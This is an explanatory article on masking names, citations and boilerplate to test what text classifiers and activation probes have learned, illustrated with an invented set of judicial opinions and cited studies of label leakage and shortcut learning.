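# Masking names and citations to test what text classifiers and activation probes have learned

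## What does masking names and citations test?

Masking tests what a text classifier has learned to rely on. A researcher deletes chosen words from labelled texts, or replaces them with neutral placeholders, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the altered and original texts. These words are usually the names of people, the works or court cases that a text cites, and the standard formulas of the institution that issued it. Masking is most useful when the label stands for something abstract, such as how a text argues. An author's name is much easier to learn than an author's way of arguing, and in many collections the two occur together.

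### Text classifiers and activation probes

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text based on its words. Researchers take texts that people have already labelled and split them into two parts. They train the classifier on the larger part, using an algorithm that adjusts its internal weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They then run it on the remaining, held-out texts, and the share it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

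*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a text classifier of the simplest kind, built to flag unsafe prompts. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. Each number is based on how often that word occurs in the prompt, scaled down for words found in most prompts and up for rare ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each word so that the weighted sum of a prompt's numbers predicts "unsafe". Because its input is single words, this classifier can't represent an argument or the order of the words. Larger classifiers such as BERT, a neural network pre-trained on general text, take order and context into account. Researchers usually fine-tune them by continuing their training on the labelled texts.

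An activation probe is also a small classifier, usually a linear one, but its input is a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces when the model processes a text. A researcher records the activations for every labelled text, leaves the model unchanged, and trains the probe to predict the label from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts one label if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes to study what individual layers of a network contribute.

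A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations at a given layer. A high score shows that a classifier can extract the property from those activations. It does not show that the model uses the property, as Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method. The probe may also have learned only something that accompanies the property in the training texts, since activations carry information about a text's wording along with whatever else the model computes from it. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of probes for malicious prompts, Naive Bayes, a word-count method, scored between 0.84 and 1.00 across combinations of datasets and rivalled the probes. Wording alone could therefore have produced most of the probes' success, though the comparison does not prove that it did.

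### Two kinds of judicial opinion

Formalist judges apply the words of a rule without considering the consequences, while purposive judges interpret the rule according to its purpose. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a party who files an appeal one day after a 15-day deadline because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalist judge dismisses the appeal, and a non-formalist judge accepts it.

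Suppose a researcher wants a classifier that separates formalist from purposive opinions. She collects 500 of each, trains on 800 of the 1,000, and finds that the classifier labels 184 of the other 200 correctly, an accuracy of 92%. Guessing would give about 50%. But one set of judges wrote all the formalist opinions and a different set wrote all the purposive ones, so anything that distinguishes the two sets of judges also distinguishes the classes. Here is an invented extract from a formalist opinion, raw and then masked.

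> Raw: Justice Harwell delivered the opinion of the Court. Under Dorsey v. Pike Lumber Co., the word "vehicle" carries its ordinary meaning, and we may not enlarge it because the result seems harsh.

> Masked: PERSON-1 FORMULA-1. Under CASE-1, the word "vehicle" carries its ordinary meaning, and we may not enlarge it because the result seems harsh.

A classifier could label the raw extract "formalist" because of several features. It could rely on Harwell's name, if that name appears in no purposive opinion, or on the cited case, because judges return to precedents that suit them. It could also use the opening formula, if the formalist judges sat on a court whose opinions begin that way and the purposive judges sat on one whose opinions begin differently. Or it could use the manner of argument, which appeals to ordinary meaning and refuses to let a harsh result count. The researcher set out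 to measure the manner of argument, but a score of 92% is compatible with any of these explanations or a mixture of them. Masking the extract removes the name, the case and the formula but keeps the argument.

Harwell's name and the Dorsey citation are *surface markers*, meaning names, citations, identifiers or stock phrases that tend to appear with a label but aren't what the label is about. *Boilerplate* is text that repeats across documents from one source, such as headers, signatures and standard formulas like the one that opens the extract. *Reasoning style* is how a text's argument is built, such as the kinds of reasons used and their order, apart from the text's subject and author. A *lexical confound* is any wording that correlates with the label, so a classifier can use it instead of the intended property. Surface markers are the obvious lexical confounds, but ordinary words can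 be confounds too. If Harwell and his colleagues heard most of the traffic cases, "vehicle" would predict the formalist class, and the masked extract still contains that word.

The example closely resembles a real study. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) had four law students label 2,748 paragraphs from United States Supreme Court opinions as "formal", "grand" or neither. "Grand" is the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's word for reasoning that weighs political, social and economic factors, and is close to "purposive" in the example. The task was hard even for people, with the students' agreement reaching 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

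Thalken and colleagues first tested the models on a simpler question, whether a paragraph contained either kind of reasoning. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal texts, had an F1 score of 0.76 for identifying such paragraphs after fine-tuning on three quarters of the labelled data. GPT-4, which received only a written description of the task, scored 0.58. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. LEGAL-BERT may have learned more about legal reasoning from fine-tuning, but it may also have learned some quirks of this collection, which GPT-4 could not have learned from a description.

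Cited cases cannot be among those quirks, because the team had replaced every case citation it could detect with a placeholder to make the students' reading easier. Wording typical of a judge or period still could be. Thalken and colleagues report the conventional account that the formal style dominated between the Civil War and the First World War and the grand style for much of the twentieth century, so an era's vocabulary probably correlates with the label to some degree. The link is looser than in the invented collection, since one judge can write paragraphs in both styles.

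### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

Testing on held-out texts guards against a classifier that has memorised individual documents, but not against one that relies on a shortcut found throughout the collection. The researcher tested her classifier on 200 opinions it had never processed, but these came from the same collection as the other 800, and Harwell's name marks the formalist class in both sets.

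*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier trained to tell posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but its predictions rested partly on header words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Without the headers, the classifier relied instead on the names of frequent posters.

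The same study then tested the classifier on web pages about Christianity and atheism from outside the newsgroups, where its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the unhelpful words by hand, reached 69.0% on those pages but scored lower than the first on the held-out newsgroup posts, 88.6% against 94.0%. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant picking the version that did worse on the web pages.

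*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general form of this problem, in which one training procedure can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently when used elsewhere. In the judicial example, a classifier that relies on names and one that relies on arguments could both score 92%, so the researcher has to change the texts to tell them apart.

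### One sentence out of two

The worry became prominent in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers produced the largest datasets. For the Stanford corpus (SNLI), each worker read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0% right, against a majority baseline (the accuracy from always predicting the most frequent label) of 34.3%. In parallel work, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reported 69.0% on the same corpus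 and beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets. The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no"; to write something that certainly followed, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or said that the scene was "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, so it had learned something from reading both, but less than its overall accuracy of 86.5% suggested.

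Replacing crowd workers with language models has not removed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the SNLI workers' instructions and trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. Ten well-chosen words were enough to exceed 60% accuracy on each machine-written set.

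These experiments keep only the part of the input that should not be enough for the task, while masking removes the part that should not matter, so the two methods complement each other. For the judicial opinions, the counterpart of the one-sentence classifier is a classifier that receives only the names and citations. Its accuracy is the marker-only baseline.

### Masking as a test and as a remedy

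Researchers mask words to measure how much a classifier's performance depends on them, or to train a classifier that cannot rely on them. These two uses, a test and a remedy, are easy to confuse because the text can be edited identically for both.

*Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used masking first as a test and then in training. The paper studies relation extraction, where a program reads a sentence and names the relation between two things mentioned in it, for example that a certain person founded a certain company. On a standard benchmark, BERT scored an F1 of 0.683 with the full sentence, 0.570 when placeholders covered both names, and 0.466 when given only the two names. BERT therefore relied a good deal on names, though some of that reliance was legitimate, because names also indicate the type of thing they refer to. When the placeholders stated that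 type, such as a person or a date, the score rose to 0.686. To reduce the reliance on names, Peng and colleagues then added a round of pre-training in which each name had a 70% chance of being replaced by a blank. They left some names visible partly so that the model could still learn what types of thing names stand for.

Researchers can also test for and reduce a classifier's reliance on keywords without masking. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, built datasets whose training and test texts shared none of the keywords that indicate a text's class, and accuracy fell sharply. They then proposed training methods that discourage reliance on keywords, and accuracy on those datasets rose substantially. Other projects use masking only as a remedy. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect evasive answers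 by politicians, replaced people's names in both question and answer, in the hope that the classifier would use the relation between the two rather than what it had memorised about the people.

Masking as a test requires comparing the raw and masked scores, and a large drop is a valid finding. Masking as a remedy succeeds if the new classifier does better on texts from other sources, as the cleaned newsgroup classifier did, even if it scores lower on texts from the original source. A successful remedy does not show what the original classifier was using. If the researcher retrains on masked opinions and gets 85%, she knows that the masked opinions contain enough information for that score, but her original classifier, which scored 92%, may not have been using that information.

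When a language model labels texts from written instructions alone, one masked copy of each text can serve as both a remedy and a test for reliance on names. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three commercial models to label people's occupation, age, country and gender from short texts that mentioned none of these. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in a remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the person in the text had a celebrity's name than when the name was made up. Replacing the name with a placeholder stopped this but made the gender labels somewhat worse. A researcher can keep the masked label as the remedy, or test for the problem by comparing it with the unmasked label and flagging every text where the two disagree.

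## How can names, citations and boilerplate give a label away?

In the invented collection of opinions, the judge's name, the cited case and the court's opening formula could each have produced the researcher's 92% in a different way, so a mask that stops one may not stop another. Some texts also contain the label itself, which is the simplest problem.

### The label is printed in the text

Datasets for detecting personality from writing contain many such texts. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits, such as introversion or extraversion, and gives each type a code such as ENFP. Researchers build an MBTI dataset by collecting people's social media posts and labeling them with the type each person claims to be. A classifier must predict the type from the posts, but people who state their type elsewhere may well mention it in their posts too.

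*Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports label leakage, meaning text that reveals the label, in three widely used MBTI datasets: 31.21% for the Kaggle dataset, 16.56% for PANDORA and 0.62% for a Twitter dataset. The sources probably explain much of the difference. The Kaggle posts come from PersonalityCafe, a forum where people discuss their types, and the PANDORA posts come from Reddit, which has forums devoted to the MBTI.

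Researchers have long known about the problem and usually filter the posts. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (2021), which used the Kaggle and PANDORA data, deleted every word that matched a personality label. *Is Personality Prediction Possible Based on Reddit Comments?* (2024) masked the type in comments of the form "I am ENFP", since about 630,000 of the comments came from forums about the test. Such filters catch only the most obvious leaks. Li and colleagues also found shorthand such as "Te", which stands for extroverted thinking, and scores from a different personality test that point to the same traits. A filter that looks for type names would miss "Te" and could leave most of the other test's scores in place.

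A classifier can score well on held-out data by copying a label printed in the text, even when the label is wrong. Li and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel a sample of 286 users from their posts, and judged 29.58% of the original labels incorrect. A classifier that copied the claimed type would have been marked correct on those users too. Judicial opinions can also reveal the label, since a judge who writes that "a purposive reading is required" names the class with the word "purposive".

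### The name identifies an author with only one label

A name gives a label away if it identifies the author and most of that author's texts have the same label. Suppose ten judges wrote the 500 formalist opinions, 50 each, and ten others wrote the purposive ones. A random split puts about 40 of each judge's opinions in the training set and 10 in the test set. A program that only stored which name goes with which label would be right about every test opinion that contained its judge's name. If each judge had written 80% of their opinions in one style, the same program would be right about 80% of the time. A researcher can count the labels for each judge before training to find out how much the names could give away.

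Names also appear outside the byline, as in the newsgroup posts used in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Signature blocks at the end of posts often contain several terms that identify one person, according to *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a change to the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

Classifiers can identify which judge wrote a ruling with high accuracy. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on rulings by three judges of the High Court of Australia, and it attributed 94.8% of the held-out rulings to the right judge. It could have used the judges' style or the names, cases and topics in their rulings, and the score doesn't separate these. In a collection where all of a judge's rulings have the same label, anything that identifies the judge also predicts the label.

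### The citations identify the author

Researchers tend to cite their own work and to return to the same work by others, so a reference list can identify an author whose name is missing. In *The Myth of the Double-Blind Review?*, Hill and Provost (2003) measured how often citations identify a paper's authors when their names are hidden, as they are from reviewers in double-blind review. They used an archive of 29,514 high-energy physics papers by 7,424 authors and tested their methods on 12,387 papers submitted between 1999 and 2002. They counted a method as right if it named at least one of a paper's authors.

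Their simplest method chose the author whose work the paper cited most often, and it was right 37% of the time. They improved on this by giving more weight to citations of rarely cited papers. If the archive holds N papers and c of them have cited a given work, a citation of that work has a weight of log(N/c). In an archive of 30,000 papers, citing a work with 3 earlier citations counts four times as much as citing one with 3,000. The weighted method was right for 40% of test papers, and for 45% of those that cited at least one work their authors had cited before. For authors with 100 or more earlier papers, the figure was 85%.

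Hill and Provost also tried a method that ignores who wrote the cited works. It compares a paper's reference list with everything each author has previously cited, giving recent citations more weight. The method was right for 26% of the test papers. After they removed all self-citations, it was right for 14%, which is still high given more than 7,000 candidates.

Bauersfeld and colleagues had far more data, from a public archive of over two million scientific papers. Their largest test had 2,070 candidate authors with about 100 papers each. They counted how often each frequently cited surname appeared in a paper's reference list and trained a small neural network to predict an author from the counts. The network was right for 54.3% of held-out papers, and for 43.3% when the researchers excluded self-citations. DistilBERT, given the full text without the reference list, reached 70.0%, and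 combining the two models gave 73.4%. Self-citations made up only 10.8% of the references on average, so deleting them leaves most of the evidence in place.

Bauersfeld and colleagues removed the title, author names and affiliations from each paper before training. They say that any name they missed would have made no difference, because DistilBERT's vocabulary contains almost no names. That is doubtful, because DistilBERT splits words outside its vocabulary into fragments, and a sequence of fragments can identify a person as well as the whole name would.

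Both studies predicted who wrote a paper, which is much harder than choosing between two labels. Suppose a classifier that used only citations identified the right judge for 54% of the opinions in the invented collection, and its wrong guesses were split evenly between formalist and purposive judges. Half of the wrong guesses would still give the right label, so the classifier would label 77% of the opinions correctly.

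### A template identifies the source

Posts from one newsgroup or opinions from one court often share a header or a standard phrase. If most texts from a source have the same label, a classifier can learn to predict the label from that shared text without identifying any author. Court names and online portal headers create this risk in legal benchmarks.

scikit-learn's *Real world datasets*, a page of the library's documentation, measures the effect on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts on 20 topics. The example uses four of the groups, on atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. A Naive Bayes classifier trained on 2,034 posts and tested on later ones had an average F1 score of 0.882 across the four groups. Without headers, signature blocks and quoted passages in the test posts, its score fell to 0.773. A new classifier, trained on posts from which the same material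 was missing, scored 0.770.

The documentation lists several cues that the original classifier could use. Header lines such as "NNTP-Posting-Host" and "Distribution" were more common in some groups than in others. Some groups had more senders from universities, whose affiliation appeared in the header or signature. The word "article" also helped, because people in some groups quoted each other more, and a quotation began with a line like "In article [number], [name] wrote".

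In posts from the Christianity and atheism groups, the header word "Posting" was almost as common in the held-out set as in the training set. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reports that in each set, only two of the posts containing the word came from the Christianity group. The survey estimates that deleting the word from one post would lower the predicted probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43, which would reverse the prediction.

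The fall from 0.882 to 0.773 probably overstates how much the four-group classifier relied on irrelevant boilerplate, because some of the deleted text was legitimate evidence of the topic. A newsgroup header contains the subject of the post, and a quoted paragraph about telescopes is good evidence that a post belongs in the space group. scikit-learn describes the deleted material as metadata that has little to do with the topic, which is true of a posting-host line but not of all the deleted text.

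### An identifier prompts recall

A classifier trained from scratch can use a name or a header only if the training texts link it to a label. A language model may not need that link, because its pre-training data may have included the document or discussions of it. The model can then produce the label from memory when given only an identifier.

Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested whether models relied on the evidence they were given or on prior knowledge of the study. They took 250 randomised cancer trials from seven major medical journals and asked three commercial models whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. 146 of the trials had, so always answering "yes" would give a majority baseline of 58.4% accuracy.

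Windisch and colleagues gave each model five versions of every trial. One had the title and abstract, one had only the title, and one had only the DOI, a code that identifies a publication. The other two had an abstract edited to report the opposite result, one without the original DOI and one with it. The table gives each model's accuracy, counting the reversed result as correct in the last two rows.

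| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and reversed abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Title, reversed abstract and original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When the models had an abstract, they relied on it. A model that answered from memory would have given the original result and scored close to zero on the reversed abstracts. Adding the original DOI lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about one percentage point each. Windisch and colleagues take this as a sign that an identifier occasionally competes with the text, but the drop is only two or three trials out of 250 and could be chance.

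The evidence for recall from the DOI alone is also weak. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.69, which includes the majority baseline. Only GPT-5.2 scored clearly above it, and even its result may not come from memory of particular trials. Windisch and colleagues point out that a DOI can indicate the publisher, journal and year, and that some journals may publish more positive trials than others. They suggest swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same publisher and year, to distinguish the two explanations.

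Titles gave the models more information. When Windisch and colleagues reversed the results, they had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles, so few titles can have stated the outcome outright. Even if a model classified all 13 correctly, it must also have classified more than three quarters of the rest correctly. It may have recognised well-known trials or inferred the result from hints such as the type of treatment, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

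The success on reversed abstracts may not carry over to reasoning style. Each abstract stated its result plainly, but few judges say in an opinion that their reasoning is formalist. When a model recognises a famous case from its name, the text may therefore contain much less to override what the model has already learned about the judge.

### How a name reaches a probe

All of this applies to activation probes too. A probe can also use a name even if it never receives the activations at the name's position in the text.

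A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token. If these lists never mixed, a researcher could hide Justice Harwell from a probe by leaving out the lists for his name. But language models have a mechanism called attention, which copies information between tokens. In simplified form, attention changes the activations of token *i* as follows:

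$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} V h_j$$

Here $h_i$ is token *i*'s list of activations before the step and $h_i'$ is the list after it. The weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much information token *i* receives from token *j*, and the matrix $V$, learned in training, determines what kind of information it receives.

Any information that attention copies into a token directly affects a linear probe's weighted sum. Suppose the information from "Harwell" would add 5 to the sum if attention copied it into "harsh", the last word of the extract, with a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.5. Later layers repeat the process, so the information can also reach "harsh" through a word in between.

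In the formula, as in most current language models, each token takes information only from itself and the tokens before it. A name in the opening line can therefore affect the activations for all the text after it, while a name in a closing signature cannot affect anything above it. BERT's attention works in both directions, so a signature can affect the whole text. Probes that use the last token or an average over all tokens, as many do, can pick up a name from anywhere in the text with either kind of model.

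To hide a name from a probe, the researcher has to replace it in the text and run the language model again. Deleting the activations at the name's position afterwards is too late, because the model may already have copied information about the name to later positions. If the name belongs to a famous judge, that information may also include what the model has learned about him, such as a reputation for formalism that the opinion never mentions. The model's design makes this copying possible, but only a comparison of raw and masked texts can show whether a particular probe depends on it.

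### When a name is legitimate evidence

Whether a classifier should use a name depends on the task. If the task is to find news reports about a certain politician, the politician's name is the best evidence, and masking it would make the task pointless. Citations are likewise good evidence of who wrote a paper, so Hill and Provost's program could reasonably use them. But citations are a shortcut when the label is supposed to describe how the paper argues.

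Citations are especially hard to mask well in a study of reasoning style, because choosing an authority is part of making an argument. A judge who cites a dictionary for the meaning of "vehicle" gives a different kind of reason from one who cites a legislative report on road deaths. Replacing both citations with CITATION-1 removes a difference that the researcher wanted the classifier to learn. Using DICTIONARY-1 and REPORT-1 instead would hide the particular works but keep that difference, much as Peng and colleagues used placeholders that hid a name but still showed whether it belonged to a person.

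## How is a masked-versus-raw comparison carried out?

A researcher first lists the markers, finds every mention of them, and replaces each mention with a placeholder, choosing between labels such as CITATION-1 and DICTIONARY-1. She checks for mentions the mask missed, then runs the classifier on both versions of the texts and compares the two scores and the predictions for each document. Finding the mentions and checking for missed ones take most of the effort, because a single name left in the text can identify a judge.

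### Listing and finding the markers

The researcher should choose which words to mask based on how the texts were collected. In the invented collection of opinions, the two classes had different judges and perhaps different courts, so she would list the names of judges and courts, the cited cases, the docket numbers and each court's stock phrases. She would also list any words that name the label, such as "purposive". She should settle the list before looking at any masked score. Otherwise she could keep adding words until accuracy fell, which would show little because almost any classifier will fail once enough of its text is gone.

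Different markers need different search methods. She can find names with named-entity recognition, which relies partly on context and so can detect people and organisations that are on no list. Most case citations follow a pattern, such as a capitalised name, "v." and another capitalised name, so a pattern search finds them quickly. It misses short forms like "the Dorsey rule", so she also has to search for the parties' names. She can find formulas by looking for long word sequences that recur in many opinions from one court.

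A word list is enough to mask label words and known names if it includes every grammatical form. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) asked language models to classify court decisions from five European countries. Many of these decisions state the right answer in the text. To mask the word for "judgment" in Polish decisions, the list needed "wyrok" and the case forms "wyroku" and "wyrokiem". For one Dutch task, Ovcharov also masked the court code in each decision's reference number, because the code identifies the body that issued the decision.

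The models received only the first 6,000 characters of each decision, and Ovcharov cut the texts to that length before masking them. Masking first would have changed the length of the text and moved the cut-off point, so the two versions would have differed in more than the label names.

### What to put in a name's place

Take the invented sentence "Harwell cites Crane, but Harwell reads the statute more narrowly." The table shows five ways to mask the names.

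| Method | Masked sentence | What the classifier can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | cites, but reads the statute more narrowly. | Only the broken grammar |
| Single placeholder | REDACTED cites REDACTED, but REDACTED reads the statute more narrowly. | The number and position of the mentions |
| Typed tag | PERSON cites PERSON, but PERSON reads the statute more narrowly. | The same, and the fact that they were people |
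| Numbered tag | PERSON-1 cites PERSON-2, but PERSON-1 reads the statute more narrowly. | The same, and which mentions refer to one person |
| Substituted name | Miller cites Lopez, but Miller reads the statute more narrowly. | The same, and whatever the new names suggest |

Researchers studying reasoning style usually need to keep track of who argues what. Deleting names or replacing them with a single placeholder or a typed tag makes it impossible to tell whether Harwell or Crane reads the statute more narrowly. Numbered tags and substituted names keep that information, but the researcher has to assign them afresh in every document. If PERSON-7 or "Miller" replaces "Harwell" throughout the collection, it identifies him as well as his name did.

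Replacing each name with another name keeps the sentences normal, which suits a model pre-trained on normal text. But a name can suggest a gender, a nationality or a period, and Wang and Song's experiment with celebrity names shows that a famous name can prompt a language model to recall facts about the person. The replacement names should therefore not belong to well-known people, and should be drawn at random from the same pool for both classes.

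Even an uninformative placeholder can help a classifier predict the label. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) studied case summaries of the kind used to test medical AI systems. The summaries come from hospital records written after the diagnosis was known, so they may contain hints of it. A word-count classifier choosing among 50 diagnosis groups got 49.1% of the summaries right. Accuracy rose to 52.5% when a placeholder replaced every diagnosis term and was 49.5% when the terms were deleted. The pattern was the same for the hospital's own patient histories, with 55.9% accuracy on the originals, 57.4% with placeholders and 55.8% with deletion.

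Zhu and colleagues think the number and position of the placeholders revealed how often and where the writer had named the diagnosis, a pattern that differs between illnesses. They recommend deleting the names instead when the classifier works on word counts. For the two language models they checked, the choice between deletion and placeholders changed the measured accuracy gap by at most 0.4 percentage points.

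Judicial opinions could leak in the same way. If purposive judges cite more cases than formalist ones, the number of CASE tags predicts the class. The researcher can test for this by training a classifier on the tags alone. If it beats the majority baseline, the tags carry label information. Whether that is a problem depends on the research question, since citing many authorities may be part of how a judge argues. For BERT or a larger language model, numbered tags are probably the best default. A second run, with the names and citations deleted instead of tagged, can check that the result does not depend on the tags.

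### Checking what the mask missed

Searching the masked texts for everything on the list catches programming mistakes, but it can't find a marker that was never on the list. Ovcharov ran a version of this check, a keyword scan for the label names, before relying on the masked scores.

Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, describes a Romanian government agency's support assistant, which answers questions using 15,073 old support tickets. The software replaced usernames and identification codes with typed tags, using search patterns and a dictionary of 417 usernames. A check for the targeted patterns found none left. The assistant then printed a technician's full name in response to a test question, because the dictionary did not cover full names in ordinary sentences. Mușetoiu collected 523 full names from e-mail headers and log lines and masked them whether the first name or the surname came first.

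Ranking the words left after masking by how well they predict the label can reveal words that the masking list missed. Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues (2017) did this with more than 126,000 rulings in *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases*. To predict each ruling from a description of the case, they first deleted the word for the ruling, such as "cassation", which means that the court quashed the decision under appeal. They then ranked the remaining words with a standard statistical test and read the top 20. The verb forms "casse" and "casser" were still in the texts, so they deleted those too.

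Şulea and colleagues ranked pairs and triples of words, hoping to find the facts on which a lawyer would base a prediction. They found fragments such as "le pourvoi" (the appeal) and "et pour etre" (and to be), and concluded that these belonged to formulas typical of a particular ruling. The classifier could therefore have relied on boilerplate even after the label words were removed. For another task, predicting when a ruling was issued, they deleted all digits, which also removed the numbers of the laws it cited.

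Synonyms and close associates of a marker are harder to remove. The words that most influenced the classifier of Zhu and colleagues included "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for a blocked intestine. Neither word names a diagnosis, and a doctor could have learned about either symptom at the bedside. A masked judicial opinion can contain similar cues, such as a judge's favourite Latin phrase or the name of the river beside the court.

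*Quasi-identifiers* are details that help to single out a person without naming them. Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, used 555 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which experts had marked 1,612 direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, and 19,197 quasi-identifiers, such as ages, nationalities and professions. Masking only the names would have left almost all the marked details in place.

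Loiseau and colleagues then had a small classifier rate how private each text was, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The original cases averaged 3.25. Masking direct identifiers lowered the average by 0.34 and masking quasi-identifiers by 0.23, but masking both lowered it by 1.86, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. The comparison with a masking test is loose, because a privacy rating doesn't measure whether anyone could identify the person. But a judge's name and the cases he likes to cite could substitute for each other in the same way, so a researcher who masks only one at a time may find two small drops and wrongly conclude that neither matters. She should test each group alone and then all together.

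A researcher can also mask in stages to see whether a heavier mask changes the score. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) had a language model explain its chess moves, masked the moves in the explanations, and asked other models to identify the move each explanation was about. Llama-3.3-70B found the move 68.0% of the time with the original explanations and 7.3% of the time with a strict mask that removed written moves. The score was still 7.3% with a heavier mask that also removed the names of squares and phrases that pointed directly to a move. With the chess position and no explanation, it was 4.7%. The strict mask had probably already removed most of the explicit hints, although 50 puzzles are too few to rule out a small effect from any that remained.

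Reading a random sample of masked texts takes longer, but a reader can notice types of marker that nobody thought to list. The sample has to be fairly large, because if the researcher reads 100 masked opinions and finds no surviving marker, up to 3% of the collection could still contain one, at the 95% confidence level.

### Ordinary words masked by mistake

A mask can also remove words that are not markers. In Mușetoiu's project, two common Romanian words entered the dictionary of usernames because log files used them as field labels in places where usernames also appeared. The software masked both words throughout the collection for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages, before someone noticed the problem in a retrieved text. Mușetoiu then added a rule that treats any supposed username found in more than 1,000 of the 15,073 tickets as an ordinary word.

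Masking ordinary words by mistake makes a classifier look more dependent on markers than it is, because some of the lost accuracy comes from losing those words. Surnames are a common cause. Past justices of the United States Supreme Court include Black, White and Day, so a careless search could delete "day" from sentences about deadlines. A frequency cap, which drops very common words from the mask, would catch that, but it might also exempt a court's name that appears in half of the opinions. It is safer to use the cap to flag words for a person to check than to drop them automatically.

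### How often masking systems fail

Most researchers will use an existing program to find names, and the error rates of recent programs depend heavily on the type of text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small, freely available model that marks personal information and replaces it with typed tags or a single placeholder. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a large synthetic test set with some labels corrected, the filter found 98.1% of the personal information, measured in tokens, and 96.8% of what it marked was correct. On a synthetic set of legal and medical questions, it found only 79.5%, and 41.4% of what it marked was correct. Part of this gap arises because the legal and medical set counts only information about the person asking the question. Further training on a tenth of that set's training data raised both figures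 to about 96%.

Context helps the filter find names. In short English test sentences, it found 99.4% of names that followed an explicit clue and 88.5% of names that stood alone. A byline or a list of cited authors often has no such clue. De Bourcy and colleagues also say the filter may miss initials, uncommon names and names surrounded by titles.

The filter can also leave in names that a masking test needs to remove, even when it works as intended. Its category for names covers private persons, and its model card lists masking a public figure as an error, but the researcher specifically needs to hide the names of judges and well-known scholars.

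The same conflict arises in *ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026), a study of synthetic Korean documents in which a person's phone number should be masked but a company's service number should not. Lee measured leakage, the share of mentions requiring masking that were left at least partly visible, and over-masking, the share of mentions requiring no masking that were at least partly masked. On human-checked examples, the four detectors that met Lee's leakage limit during development had leakage of 1.14% to 4.18% and over-masking of 2.52% to 5.04%, depending on the detector and its settings. Before it was trained to make the distinction, one of these detectors had 19.25% leakage and 99.16% over-masking.

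On documents written by a different program, the tuned systems leaked up to 4.95% and over-masked between 11% and 34%. This over-masking may be harmless or even useful in a masking test, since a company's phone number identifies a document's source. Leakage is more relevant to the researcher.

A leakage rate of a few percent per mention can affect many documents. Suppose a program misses 3% of mentions, independently of one another, and each opinion mentions its judge eight times. The chance that at least one mention survives is

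$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 0.22$$

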